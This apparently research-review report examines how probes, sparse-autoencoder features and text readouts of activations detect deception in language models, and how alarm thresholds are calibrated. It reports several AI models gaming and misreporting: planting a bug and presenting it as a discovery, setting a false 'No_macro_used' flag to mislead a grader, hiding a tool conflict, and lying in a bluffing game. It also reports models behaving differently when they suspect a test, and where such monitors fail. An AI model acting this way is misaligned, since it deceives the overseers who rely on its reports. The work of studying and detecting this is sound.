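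### Lies that failed

Kumar tests more directly what a probe detects. In one of his datasets, Gemma 3 had instructions in its system prompt to give false answers to factual questions. Between 29% and 41% of the responses labelled deceptive, depending on model size, contained the correct answer anyway. Kumar kept these responses and compared them with the false ones.

The probe scored successful lies and responses that contained the correct answer almost identically. The AUROC was 1.000 for the lies and 0.998 for the other responses on the 27-billion-parameter model, and 0.998 and 0.999 on the 4-billion-parameter model. So a response could give the user the right answer and still get a score typical of a lie.

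The probe may detect an intention to deceive. A high score would then be correct even when the answer is accidentally true, because someone who tries to lie and fails still meant to deceive. Alternatively, the probe may detect a trace that the instruction to answer falsely leaves in the activations, whatever the model goes on to do. Kumar thinks the matching scores favour the second explanation but don't rule out the first. Training on responses in several styles doesn't settle the question, because the improved probe may only have learned to detect traces of the prompt that persist across styles.

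Kumar identified failed lies by searching each response for the text of the correct answer, which can misclassify successful lies. For example, if the question is about France's capital, "It isn't Paris, it's Lyon" would count as a failed lie because it contains "Paris". If the failed group contains many such responses, the matching scores are less surprising. Reading a sample by hand would show how common they are.

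Which of the two readings is correct matters for a response trigger. A developer can already read the system prompts it writes, so it gains little from a probe that recognises instructions to lie. A scheming model would not have been told to lie, so a probe that depends on such an instruction could miss the scheming.

Kumar says a definitive test would need deception that arises without any manipulation of the system prompt. A useful version would hold the prompt fixed and compare runs in which the model deceived with runs in which it didn't. If the probe still separated them, the prompt couldn't be the explanation. The hidden-goal tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues come close, because their probes distinguished a model's real hidden goal from goals it didn't have. Recognizing an instruction to lie wouldn't explain that result well. But the researchers trained the goal into the model, so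 the probe may have responded to a topic that training made distinctive.

### Can activations show what a model believes?

Even if researchers solved these problems and had perfect labels, a probe might not measure the model's beliefs, as Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones based on the activations of Meta's LLaMA 30B. The probes were right about 81–83% of the time on scientific facts from a topic they hadn't trained on. On negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions only to 53–60%.

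The probes had apparently learned something that accompanies truth in simple sentences. It could have been "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" or "true or asserted in textbooks". More data can rule out some of these candidates, but researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and many such properties coincide with truth in those statements. Deception has a similar problem, since researchers can confidently label only the cases that were obvious to them.

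Their philosophical objection would apply even to an accurate probe. They imagine a man who makes excellent share price forecasts by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares. A probe may be in the man's position, because it is trained to extract accurate answers from a model's activations, whether or not the model uses the same information in that way.

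Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions from the philosopher Harding for a pattern of activations to represent something. The pattern must carry information about it, the model must use the pattern to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent it. A high AUROC is evidence only for the first condition. A researcher could test the second by altering the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

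Language models may still have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that training a system to predict the next word doesn't rule them out, since keeping track of what is true may help it predict. They consider whether language models have beliefs a largely empirical question.

Smith and colleagues use a different account, on which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict what it does. The belief doesn't need its own pattern inside the model. They compare such a belief to a chess program's habit of playing discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may not represent discovered attacks internally, because each move comes from a fresh search. If a model's deception worked like this, there might be no common pattern for a probe to learn. A low score would then be poor evidence of honesty, just as the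 uncle's case makes a high score poor evidence of belief.

### Ways around the labelling problem

Some researchers have stopped labelling deception and label lies instead, meaning statements that the model itself believes to be false. This definition leaves out intent. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. This would exclude Kumar's failed lies. But every lie still comes with an instruction to deceive, so a probe could learn to recognise the instruction. The method also still assumes that the model's belief is the same in both conversations.

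Labels for lies can also be wrong because of ordinary labelling errors. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the answer key for Harm-Pressure Choice, one of the sets on which Moustafa and colleagues tested their probe. The model, which was trained to answer without refusing, disagreed with the key on 34% of the Llama 3.3 70B responses marked as lies and 13% of those marked honest. The checking model will have made mistakes too. Random labelling errors would pull an AUROC towards 0.5, so they can't alone explain why Moustafa and colleagues' probe scored 0.31 on this set, but they make any result on it harder to interpret.

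A probe for lies may also miss deception that contains no false statement. An agent that deletes an error log and reports that the log contains no errors has told the truth. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive with misleading statements that weren't false. A follow-up question such as "Did you hide anything?" would force the agent to confess or lie outright. But the model's answer can't serve as the label for deception, because models sometimes confess falsely. When Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions to the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, it gave four false confessions, including that it had a hidden objective. Asking is still worthwhile, since a 2025 Anthropic study found that models classified their own statements as truthful or not with an average AUROC of 0.82, and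 its best technique raised this only to 0.88.

**Written reasoning.** When a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, researchers can usually label the example deceptive with confidence. Smith and colleagues consider this a sound method for current models. However, it labels any deception the model doesn't write down as honest. Every example labelled deceptive then contains incriminating language, and a probe can do well by detecting that language. Such a probe would add little to reading the reasoning. It might also fail on a future model that could plan a deception without writing it out, which is when an internal signal would be most useful.

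**Model organisms** are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the result. Because this training acts on behaviour, a model may learn to say false things without believing otherwise. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The researchers who built the sandbagging models for the UK AI Security Institute's auditing exercise had written that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

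Cooney and colleagues tried to do better with models trained to assume the user's gender and deny knowing it. They discarded any response in which the model's reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, and they tested for the belief in tasks unlike those in its training. In one, the user asked for a French translation of "I was very pleased with the trip", where the ending of the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. Their two versions used the trained gender in 60% and 78% of such tasks, compared with 49% for the Liars' Bench version. A model that holds the belief wouldn't necessarily reach 100%, since it can often answer without using it. But if a model has no belief about the user's gender when it denies having one, it isn't lying, and a low probe score is correct.

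Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is circular. Showing that a model secretly believes something is a kind of lie detection, so researchers can include only lies that some existing method already exposes. The test set therefore leaves out the lies that are hardest to detect.

**Cases from deployment.** An agent's actions can be better evidence of its beliefs than anything it says in conversation. If a coding agent rewrites a failing test and then reports that its code passes, the record of its edits contradicts the impression it gave. But training may have rewarded reports of success, in which case the report is closer to a learned habit than to strategic deception. In November 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models didn't yet deceive strategically in natural settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite more recent and more serious incidents, but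 investigators still have to work out why each agent acted as it did.

For a response trigger, it may be better to leave that question open and define the target as a false report, as Zhang and colleagues did. Smith and colleagues also see value in detecting specific, observable behaviours in current models, but they warn that success at this may reveal little about strategic deception.

A probe trained on simple lies might also detect scheming. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they argue that nobody can currently test it, and that developers need evidence that the probe works before they take costly steps based on its score. In existing tests, probes have transferred poorly between kinds of lie, which is a good reason not to assume that they will detect scheming.

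### If an alarm only starts an inquiry

A defender of triggers can reply that an alarm doesn't have to prove intent if it only prompts an investigation. Cooney and colleagues similarly distinguish a strong hope for lie detectors from a weak one. The strong hope, which they judge to be well out of reach, is that detectors will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with probability at least 95%". The weak hope, which they judge plausible, is that detectors will be useful alongside other auditing tools, even if the detectors respond to misbehaviour in general. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) likewise recommends using its internal readout as one signal in an audit, alongside other checks.

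This reply is largely right, and it makes the labelling problem easier to handle. To catch false reports of completed work, a developer can check reports against logs and measure how often the probe flags the false ones, without deciding what the model intended. But Smith and colleagues count deeper investigation among the burdensome steps that need evidence behind them. If the probe mostly recognises role-play, staff will spend much of their time investigating fiction, so the developer still needs to know what else raises the score in its own traffic.

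The inquiry also has to use evidence other than the score and the transcript. An investigator can compare the agent's claims with its logs, ask the same question in a setting where telling the truth has no downside for the agent, or rerun the task after giving the agent different information about who is watching. The results may show that a report was false. They may also show that the agent misreports only when it expects nobody to check, which would be evidence of strategic deception.

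A reviewer who writes "the model lied" is making a claim about what the model believed. Writing "the model tried to deceive us" also makes a claim about its aims. An alarm alone supports neither claim, but it does allow the reviewer to write: "This response scored above the agreed threshold because the model's activations resembled those in the probe's deceptive training examples, and we do not yet know why."

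## Do sparse-autoencoder features or text readouts of activations make better evidence?

A probe gives a reviewer a score but no explanation for it. A sparse-autoencoder feature seems to offer more because it comes with a label. If a feature labelled "hiding information from a supervisor" triggered an alarm, the reviewer could see which words in the transcript activated the feature, read other texts that activate it, and decide whether the label fits.

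A detector built on many features could also show how much each feature contributed to its score. Suppose the features for secrecy, quoted speech and apologies have weights of 2, 1 and −1, and their activity on a response is 0.5, 3 and 1. The score is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, and most of it comes from quoted speech, so the reviewer has a good reason to doubt the alarm. But this only helps if the features detect deception about as well as a probe does and their labels are accurate.

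### Detection with features instead of raw activations

Besides their detectors on raw activations, Cundy and Gleave tried one based on sparse autoencoders. It was generally less accurate.

Moustafa and colleagues compared sparse features with raw activations from the same layer of Gemma 2 27B, training probes on each with the same mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The table shows AUROCs for the logistic probes. The ceilings again come from probes trained on labelled examples from each test set.

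| Test set | Raw activations | Sparse features | Ceiling, raw | Ceiling, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Gender Secret | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The two versions perform about equally well, but on three of the four sets neither clearly beats guessing, so this is weak evidence that features make an equally good detector. The ceilings are more informative, because they suggest that the features keep most of the information that separates honest from deceptive cases. An autoencoder calculates its features from the activation, so it can't add information. It could only make the existing information easier to use, and it didn't do so here. Moustafa and colleagues ran no thorough significance tests, so differences of a few hundredths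 shouldn't count as evidence for either version.

### Labels, activity and control

*The Secret Agenda* tested deception labels on lies told in a game adapted from Secret Hitler, a party game in which players secretly belong to the Liberal or Fascist team. Each model received an invented transcript of earlier rounds that stopped at a decisive moment. The model is the hidden leader of the Fascists, and the other players demand to know its team. A law in the game forbids lying, but the incoming president can pardon anyone who breaks it. The model will probably lose if it tells the truth but may win if it claims to be a Liberal.

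All 38 models lied at least once. Some played only twice, so the study is poor evidence of how often each model would lie. The lying didn't depend on the political theme, since all six models that played a version with Snails and Slugs also lied.

The researchers then examined features in one of Google's Gemma models. Those labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active.

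The researchers adjusted more than 100 features in Llama 3.3 70B with labels related to deception, including "tactical deception and misdirection methods", to see whether the model would stop lying. Even with these features at their minimum setting, the model still claimed to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs. Turning features up didn't stop the lies either. However, adjusting a feature for a simpler concept, bananas, could stop the model from mentioning them.

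These results don't simply show that deception features fail, because there are three different ways in which a feature could disappoint a reviewer:

- **The label is wrong.** Someone can check this by reading a broad sample of the texts that activate the feature, including texts that activate it only weakly.
- **The feature is inactive during the lies that matter.** This can happen even if the label is fair. A feature for misinformation in the news may respond to articles about misinformation and have no reason to respond to a player's bluff.
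- **The feature is active but doesn't control the behaviour.** The model may carry the same information in other features, so that removing one changes little.

The Gemma results are evidence that features were inactive, while the Llama results are evidence that features didn't control the model's behavior. Because the models were different, the study doesn't show that any single feature failed in both ways, and it doesn't prove that any label was wrong.

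For a response trigger, inactivity is the worst of these failures, because a feature that is inactive during lies can't raise an alarm. A lack of control matters less, because the trigger needs a feature that reliably accompanies deception, whether or not it causes it. Even the secrecy feature may not be reliable in this way. The whole game is about secret teams, so the feature could be just as active when a player honestly reveals its team.

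*The Secret Agenda* had more success when it ignored the labels. Its researchers wrote 149 prompts about insider trading and compared feature activity on responses that made the trade with activity on refusals. The two groups formed visibly separate clusters. But in the smaller Llama model, for which labels were available, the features that differed most included "quantity fields in structured data" and "trade execution code patterns". A response that places an order naturally contains quantities and code, while a refusal doesn't. The clusters may therefore separate trading from refusing, whether or not the model is honest about what it did.

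### Describing an activation in sentences

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that replaces feature labels with written descriptions. The introductory post, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explains that the outputs of tools such as sparse autoencoders are still complex and need interpretation. The technical paper is *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026).

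A natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models, both based on the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recreate the activation. If h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction, training tries to minimize the average of

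‖h − R(z)‖²,

which is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained. A value of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8, so between 20% and 40% of the variation was missing from the reconstructions.

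This objective doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. This training gave the verbalizer a sensible style but may also have taught it to write plausible guesses.

The two models could also have learned a private code, with information hidden in the choice or order of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests most of the information was in the text's ordinary meaning.

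Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, which the researchers took as a sign that it had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The researchers then used an attribution graph, which estimates how much individual sparse-autoencoder features contribute to an output. In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were already active as the model read the problem, and they outweighed a feature for the tool's 92. This supports the descriptions' account of where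 the answer came from, but it doesn't establish what the model intended by not mentioning the conflict.

The audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, found an example closer to scheming. The model was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one anyway and added a line that set "No_macro_used=True". According to the descriptions, it was treating the line as a way to mislead a grader. None of this reasoning appeared in its written output.

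Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions by editing them. They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions back into activations, subtracted one from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation. If the description had captured something the model was using, the model's behaviour should change to match the edit.

The researchers tried this on a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, followed by a user's request for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in the system prompt. The resulting adjustment made the model much more likely to give an odd number and worked better than a random adjustment. The edit didn't insert the word "odd", so simply planting the answer is unlikely to explain the effect.

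The test has limits. The original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reliably reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. In another test, on a planned rhyme, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description worked only about half the time. A successful edit also supports only the edited part of a description, and the sentences around it could still be made up.

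The descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model has read. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that didn't appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that statements repeated across neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual statements.

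All these checks used claims about the input text, which anyone can check against the text. A claim that the model wants to mislead a grader can't be checked this way. The patterns may also hold for such claims, but nobody has measured how often they do.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came close to building an alarm when they measured whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They described the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and had a grader flag the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. The grader flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

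The researchers had no direct record of the model's suspicion that it was being tested, so they tried to change that suspicion and see whether the measure changed too. Adjusting the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test moved the measure in the expected direction on all six evaluations they tried. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations where they tried it. This is good evidence that the measure tracks suspicion to some extent, though the researchers warn that a score of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

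Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions also raised a flag, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the 95% Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate is about 1% to 13%, so a result just above 5% could be noise. The rate also depends on how many tokens are checked. If false alarms at different tokens were independent, checking 500 tokens instead of 50 would raise a 4% rate to about 34%.

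The measure can also miss suspicion. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the measure flagged fewer transcripts than a search of the model's written reasoning did. The randomly sampled tokens seldom fell in the short passage where the model mentioned its suspicion, and the descriptions of nearby tokens didn't mention it either.

In a direct comparison with sparse features, the same researchers asked an AI auditing agent to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim. Other researchers had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score responses during training. For example, it would add chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models preferred this.

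With a natural-language autoencoder, the auditing agent could discover the underlying aim without access to the training data. Sparse-autoencoder features didn't reliably improve its success. They showed individual habits, such as the one involving chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. However, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions depended on the layer, and at a later layer they still mentioned specific habits but no longer reward models.

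### Listing the words a model is ready to use

Anthropic's other method, the Jacobian lens, gives a list of words instead of a description. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* introduced it in July 2026 and drew a comparison to the small part of brain activity that a person can notice and describe. The technical paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argues that language models have a similar set of internal representations, which they can report and use in reasoning.

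The method starts by asking what would happen if someone changed an activation slightly. The change would pass through the remaining layers and affect what the model is likely to write, both at that token and at later ones. For a small change, the effect is approximately linear, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it. Anthropic's researchers calculated this matrix across 1,000 passages and took the average, J. For an activation h, the lens then gives

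lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)).

Here W is the matrix the model normally uses to score every token in its vocabulary, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked words are those the activation tends, on average, to make the model say now or later. Averaging separates a general tendency to use a word from the effects of one particular passage. The lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they mainly show the next word.

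To check that the words shown by the lens affected the model's answers, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport. Before it answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the "Soccer" part of the activation with an equal amount of "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

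In the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in a codebase and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The lens's word list included "panic" when the model changed course. "Fake" appeared as the model wrote that it would add the bug, before its own text contained any word related to deception. When the model edited a file of scores instead of improving the system, the list included "manipulation" and "realistic".

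In another case, very similar to the rigged arithmetic test, the model silently replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value. "Hiding" appeared in the lens before the wrong output had arrived. The researchers attribute the word's early appearance to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. A trigger based on "hiding" would have raised an alarm before there was anything to conceal.

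The word "fake" in a readout is also ambiguous. When an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results, "fake" and "fraud" appeared as the model read them, because it had detected someone else's deception. In a blackmail test, "fake" and "fictional" reflected suspicion that the scenario wasn't real. The lens lists concepts without showing how they relate, so a reader can't tell from the word alone what is fake or who faked it.

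The researchers used the blackmail test to find out whether suspicion of being tested affected Sonnet 4.5's behaviour. They removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, including "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13.

The fall to 3% is partly expected, because the lens finds directions that make the model say those words. The change in blackmail is stronger evidence, since none of the 28 words refers to blackmail. It suggests that in some runs the model had held back because it recognised the test. In most runs with those directions removed, the model still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

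The lens also showed signs of trained misbehaviour in the Haiku model with the hidden aim. "Reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 words at the start of its responses, even on unrelated questions such as a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared for a version without the aim.

They found a similar pattern in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "secretly", "trick" and "fraud" appeared near the top of the list when the researchers made the model's response begin with "I". These words were almost absent from the original model, but they were already common after it had trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. They may therefore show that a model has learned about a form of deception before it practises it. That would be a useful early warning, but it isn't evidence that a particular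 response is deceptive.

### What a reviewer could verify

The Mythos Preview case shows how to use such readouts well. A reviewer can open the script and see that it contains a macro and a line in which the model denies this, which establishes a false report without interpretability. The verbalizer's description adds a possible motive, that the model wanted to mislead a grader. The reviewer could test this by removing any sign of a grader from the task and rerunning it many times. If the false line appears less often, the proposed motive gains support from evidence independent of the verbalizer.

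A readout is harder to use when the record contains no contradiction. The verbalizer is itself a language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that its output could include inferences that go beyond what the activation contains, presented as part of the model's thinking. A probe is less likely to add such inferences because it only computes a weighted sum, although it can still respond to the wrong thing. The Jacobian lens is also a fixed calculation and can't write a false explanation, but the reader has to interpret its output, and a reader who already suspects deception may see it in a word like "hiding".

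For either method, the absence of suspicious words is weak evidence of honesty. The part of an activation that the Jacobian lens captures accounts for at most about 10% of its variation, and the lens can identify only concepts that fit into a single token. The model can do routine work without using this part, and the researchers note that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass it too. A natural-language autoencoder may miss a hidden trigger that the model cannot put into words. An ordinary probe might still detect that trigger, as Anthropic's did on its sleeper agents.

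Compute requirements also affect where each method could fit in a safety response. The Jacobian lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer and could run on a large share of a model's traffic. A natural-language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens per activation, and its developers consider it impractical for covering whole transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. It is therefore suited to investigating passages that something else has flagged.

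Most of the evidence for both methods comes from Anthropic's work on its own models, though outsiders can now test the methods on open models. Anthropic has released trained natural-language autoencoders for several of these, and *J-Space*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tries to reproduce a small example of the Jacobian lens. Before letting a word list or a description trigger a safety response, a developer would need to run the method on a large sample of honest work and count how often "fake", "secretly" or a story about misleading a grader appears there too.

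## How is an alarm threshold set, and how much data does it need?

A developer sets an alarm threshold by scoring many honest cases and choosing a level that few of them exceed. This doesn't require any deceptive cases, which are much harder to collect. The developer later uses deceptive cases to measure how many of them the threshold catches.

Setting an alarm threshold takes five steps: decide what counts as one case, collect honest cases from the setting where the probe will run, choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, set the threshold on one sample, and test it on another. Mistakes in the first two steps are the most serious, because a larger sample doesn't correct them.

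### What counts as one case

A probe can raise an alarm on a token, a turn, a response or an agent's whole run. The right unit is the one the developer will act on. If an alarm leads someone to review the whole run, the relevant false positive rate is the share of honest runs with at least one alarm, even if the probe scores every turn separately.

The rates per turn and per run can be far apart. Suppose each honest turn has a probability p of raising a false alarm, and a run has n turns. If false alarms on different turns are independent, the chance that the run has none is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one is

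1 − (1 − p)^n.

The agent runs of Zhang and colleagues averaged 16 turns. At that length, the formula gives about a 15% chance of a false alarm per run if the false-alarm rate is 1% per turn, and about 28% if it is 2%. A run of 60 turns, the longest their benchmark allowed, would have a 45% chance at 1% per turn.

Turns in a real run are not independent, because each turn's activations depend on the earlier text. Whatever raised the score on turn 5 is usually still present on turn 6. False alarms therefore cluster in a few runs, such as one that consists entirely of fiction about a con artist, and fewer runs are affected than the formula predicts. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that, however the turns depend on each other, the rate per run is at least p and at most n × p. With a rate of 1% per turn over 16 turns, the rate per run is between 1%, if the same runs raise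 alarms on every turn, and 16%, if no run raises more than one.

A developer can avoid guessing how much turns depend on each other by calibrating on whole runs. If one high-scoring turn is enough to trigger an alarm, each honest run is scored by its highest turn, and that score already reflects any dependence between turns. The drawback is a smaller sample, since 299 runs of 16 turns contain 4,784 scored turns but count as only 299 cases.

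Sometimes even a run is too small a unit. In one of Gao's experiments, an agent attempted each task ten times, as it might in a system that retries failures, and the unit was the whole set. The highest score among ten honest attempts tends to be higher than the score of one, so the threshold has to rise. With a 5% limit on false alarms, a text-based monitor caught 5 of 14 harmful cases when Gao counted one attempt per task, and 2 of 38 when he counted all ten. The samples are small, but they show that a detection rate for single attempts is a poor guide to how well a monitor will work in a system that retries.

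Factory inspection has the same problem. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) recommends grouping images from the same batch or specimen, because they are not independent evidence about future products. For a language model, a thousand nearly identical requests from one customer's script may provide little more evidence than a single request.

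### Honest cases from the right setting

A threshold set on convenient honest examples, such as a public set of tidy instructions, can produce too many false positives on real users' prompts. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured this for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate using 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. A linear probe on Llama 2 then flagged about 20% of harmless prompts written by real users, and another detector, which compares activations with stored examples across the layers, flagged about 24%.

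A threshold can also flag less text than intended. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set a probe's threshold so that 10% of scores on general text would exceed it. The share was 12.7% on chat instructions but 3.8% on answers full of numbers. A threshold that is too high for its setting misses cases that a correct one would catch.

A probe can still work when its threshold fails. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector of hidden triggers that still separated normal prompts from triggered ones when the type of task changed, with an AUROC of 0.874 on the hardest type. But the scores for normal prompts shifted, so a threshold set on one type of task could be badly wrong on another. In such a case, the developer can keep the probe and set a new threshold.

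For a deception probe, the honest cases should therefore come from the product itself, with its system prompts, tools and typical run length. They should include honest work that resembles deception, such as fiction, negotiation practice and tasks with confidential information, in the same proportions as in real use. If the product serves very different groups of users, the false-alarm rate is worth checking separately for each group. In Gao's test of agents facing malicious instructions, the text-based monitor flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall, but 14.3% of those involving the messaging app Slack.

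Nobody knows for certain that real traffic is honest, as they do with curated examples. Suppose a developer collects 3,000 runs, assumes they are all honest, and sets the threshold at the highest score. If the top-scoring run was deceptive, the alarm will miss similar runs. Someone should check the highest-scoring runs against logs before using them, and should remove a run only if the logs show that the model's report was false. Removing runs merely for scoring high would make the false-positive rate look lower than it is.

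### How many honest cases are enough?

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how many alarms people can investigate. If agents complete 20,000 honest runs a day and staff can properly review 20 alarms, the acceptable rate is 0.1%.

If the false-alarm budget is a, the lowest threshold that meets it is the probe score s that exactly a fraction a of all honest cases would exceed. The developer can't observe s, but can score n honest cases and set the threshold at the highest of those scores.

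This fails only if all n cases happen to score below s. Each does so with probability 1 − a, so if the cases are independent, the probability that they all do is (1 − a)^n. To be 95% confident of meeting the budget, the developer needs

(1 − a)^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − a).

For a budget of 5%, the minimum is 59 cases, because 0.95^58 is about 0.051, which is slightly too high, and 0.95^59 is about 0.048. The table gives the minimum for other budgets. Its last column gives the average rate for such a threshold, 1/(n + 1).

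| Budget for false positives | Minimum number of independent honest cases | Average false-positive rate of the resulting threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 59 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 299 | 0.33% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.033% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 0.0033% |

For small budgets, the minimum is roughly 3 divided by the budget, so a budget ten times stricter needs ten times as many cases.

The last column shows a disadvantage of using the minimum number of honest cases. To be confident that the false alarm rate is under 5%, the developer has to accept a threshold that usually allows only 1.7%, and this stricter threshold misses more deception. With more honest cases, the developer can set the threshold below the highest honest score and miss less deception.

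Gao gives the general rule. Sort m honest scores from highest to lowest and consider setting the threshold at the r-th highest, with an alarm only for scores strictly above it. This breaks the budget only if fewer than r of the m cases scored above s, which has a probability of

Σ C(m, i) × a^i × (1 − a)^(m − i), summed from i = 0 to r − 1,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of m. The developer uses the largest r that keeps this probability at or below 5%. With 100 cases and a budget of 5%, the probability is 0.6% for the highest score, 3.7% for the second highest and 11.8% for the third, so the threshold is the second-highest score. With 372 cases it would be the twelfth highest. If even the highest score fails the test, there isn't enough data and the rule sets no threshold.

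A simpler and common method, used by Tehabsim and colleagues, is to choose the score that 5% of the calibration cases exceed. This leaves no margin for sampling error. If exactly five of 100 honest cases score above a threshold, its true false-positive rate is above 5% about 62% of the time. That may be acceptable for comparing detectors, but a response trigger needs a margin if its false-positive rate must stay within 5%.

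Cundy and Gleave had too little data to set strict thresholds for their lie detector. They wanted false-positive rates as low as 0.01% but had about 300 examples for choosing the threshold. At the point where none of the honest examples raised an alarm, the detector still caught 50–60% of the deceptive ones. They had no principled way to choose a stricter threshold because, with no honest examples scoring higher, they couldn't measure any further drop in the false-positive rate.

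On the much larger full dataset, catching 50% of deceptive responses corresponded to a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. The threshold was therefore a good one, but 300 examples were too few to show this. Even if all 300 had been honest, the chance of seeing no false alarms would have been 97% at a true false-positive rate of 0.01%, 74% at 0.1% and 5% at 1%. Cundy and Gleave conclude that distinguishing between such strict thresholds takes thousands of examples.

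### Fixing the threshold before the test

After setting the threshold, the developer tests it on cases that were not used to choose it. For example, if 3 of 1,000 new honest runs raise an alarm, the developer can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below about 0.8%. The test should also include deceptive cases, because the calculation above does not guarantee that the probe catches any minimum share of them.

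Researchers often choose the threshold on the test data, which makes a monitor look better than it would be in use. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured the difference for language models that read an agent's transcript and score how suspicious it is. In part of the benchmark, a user splits a harmful project into requests that look innocent. A monitor gets credit for timing only if its first alarm comes after the agent's first harmful step and before the project is complete.

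For their main results, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best timing while flagging no more than 10% of harmless test transcripts. They then repeated the analysis with thresholds fixed in advance on a separate tenth of the harmless transcripts, using 500 random splits. The share of attacks caught barely changed, but the share caught at the right time fell by about 12 percentage points on average. For one monitor, that share fell from 43% to 26%, which put it behind a simpler monitor it had beaten in the main results.

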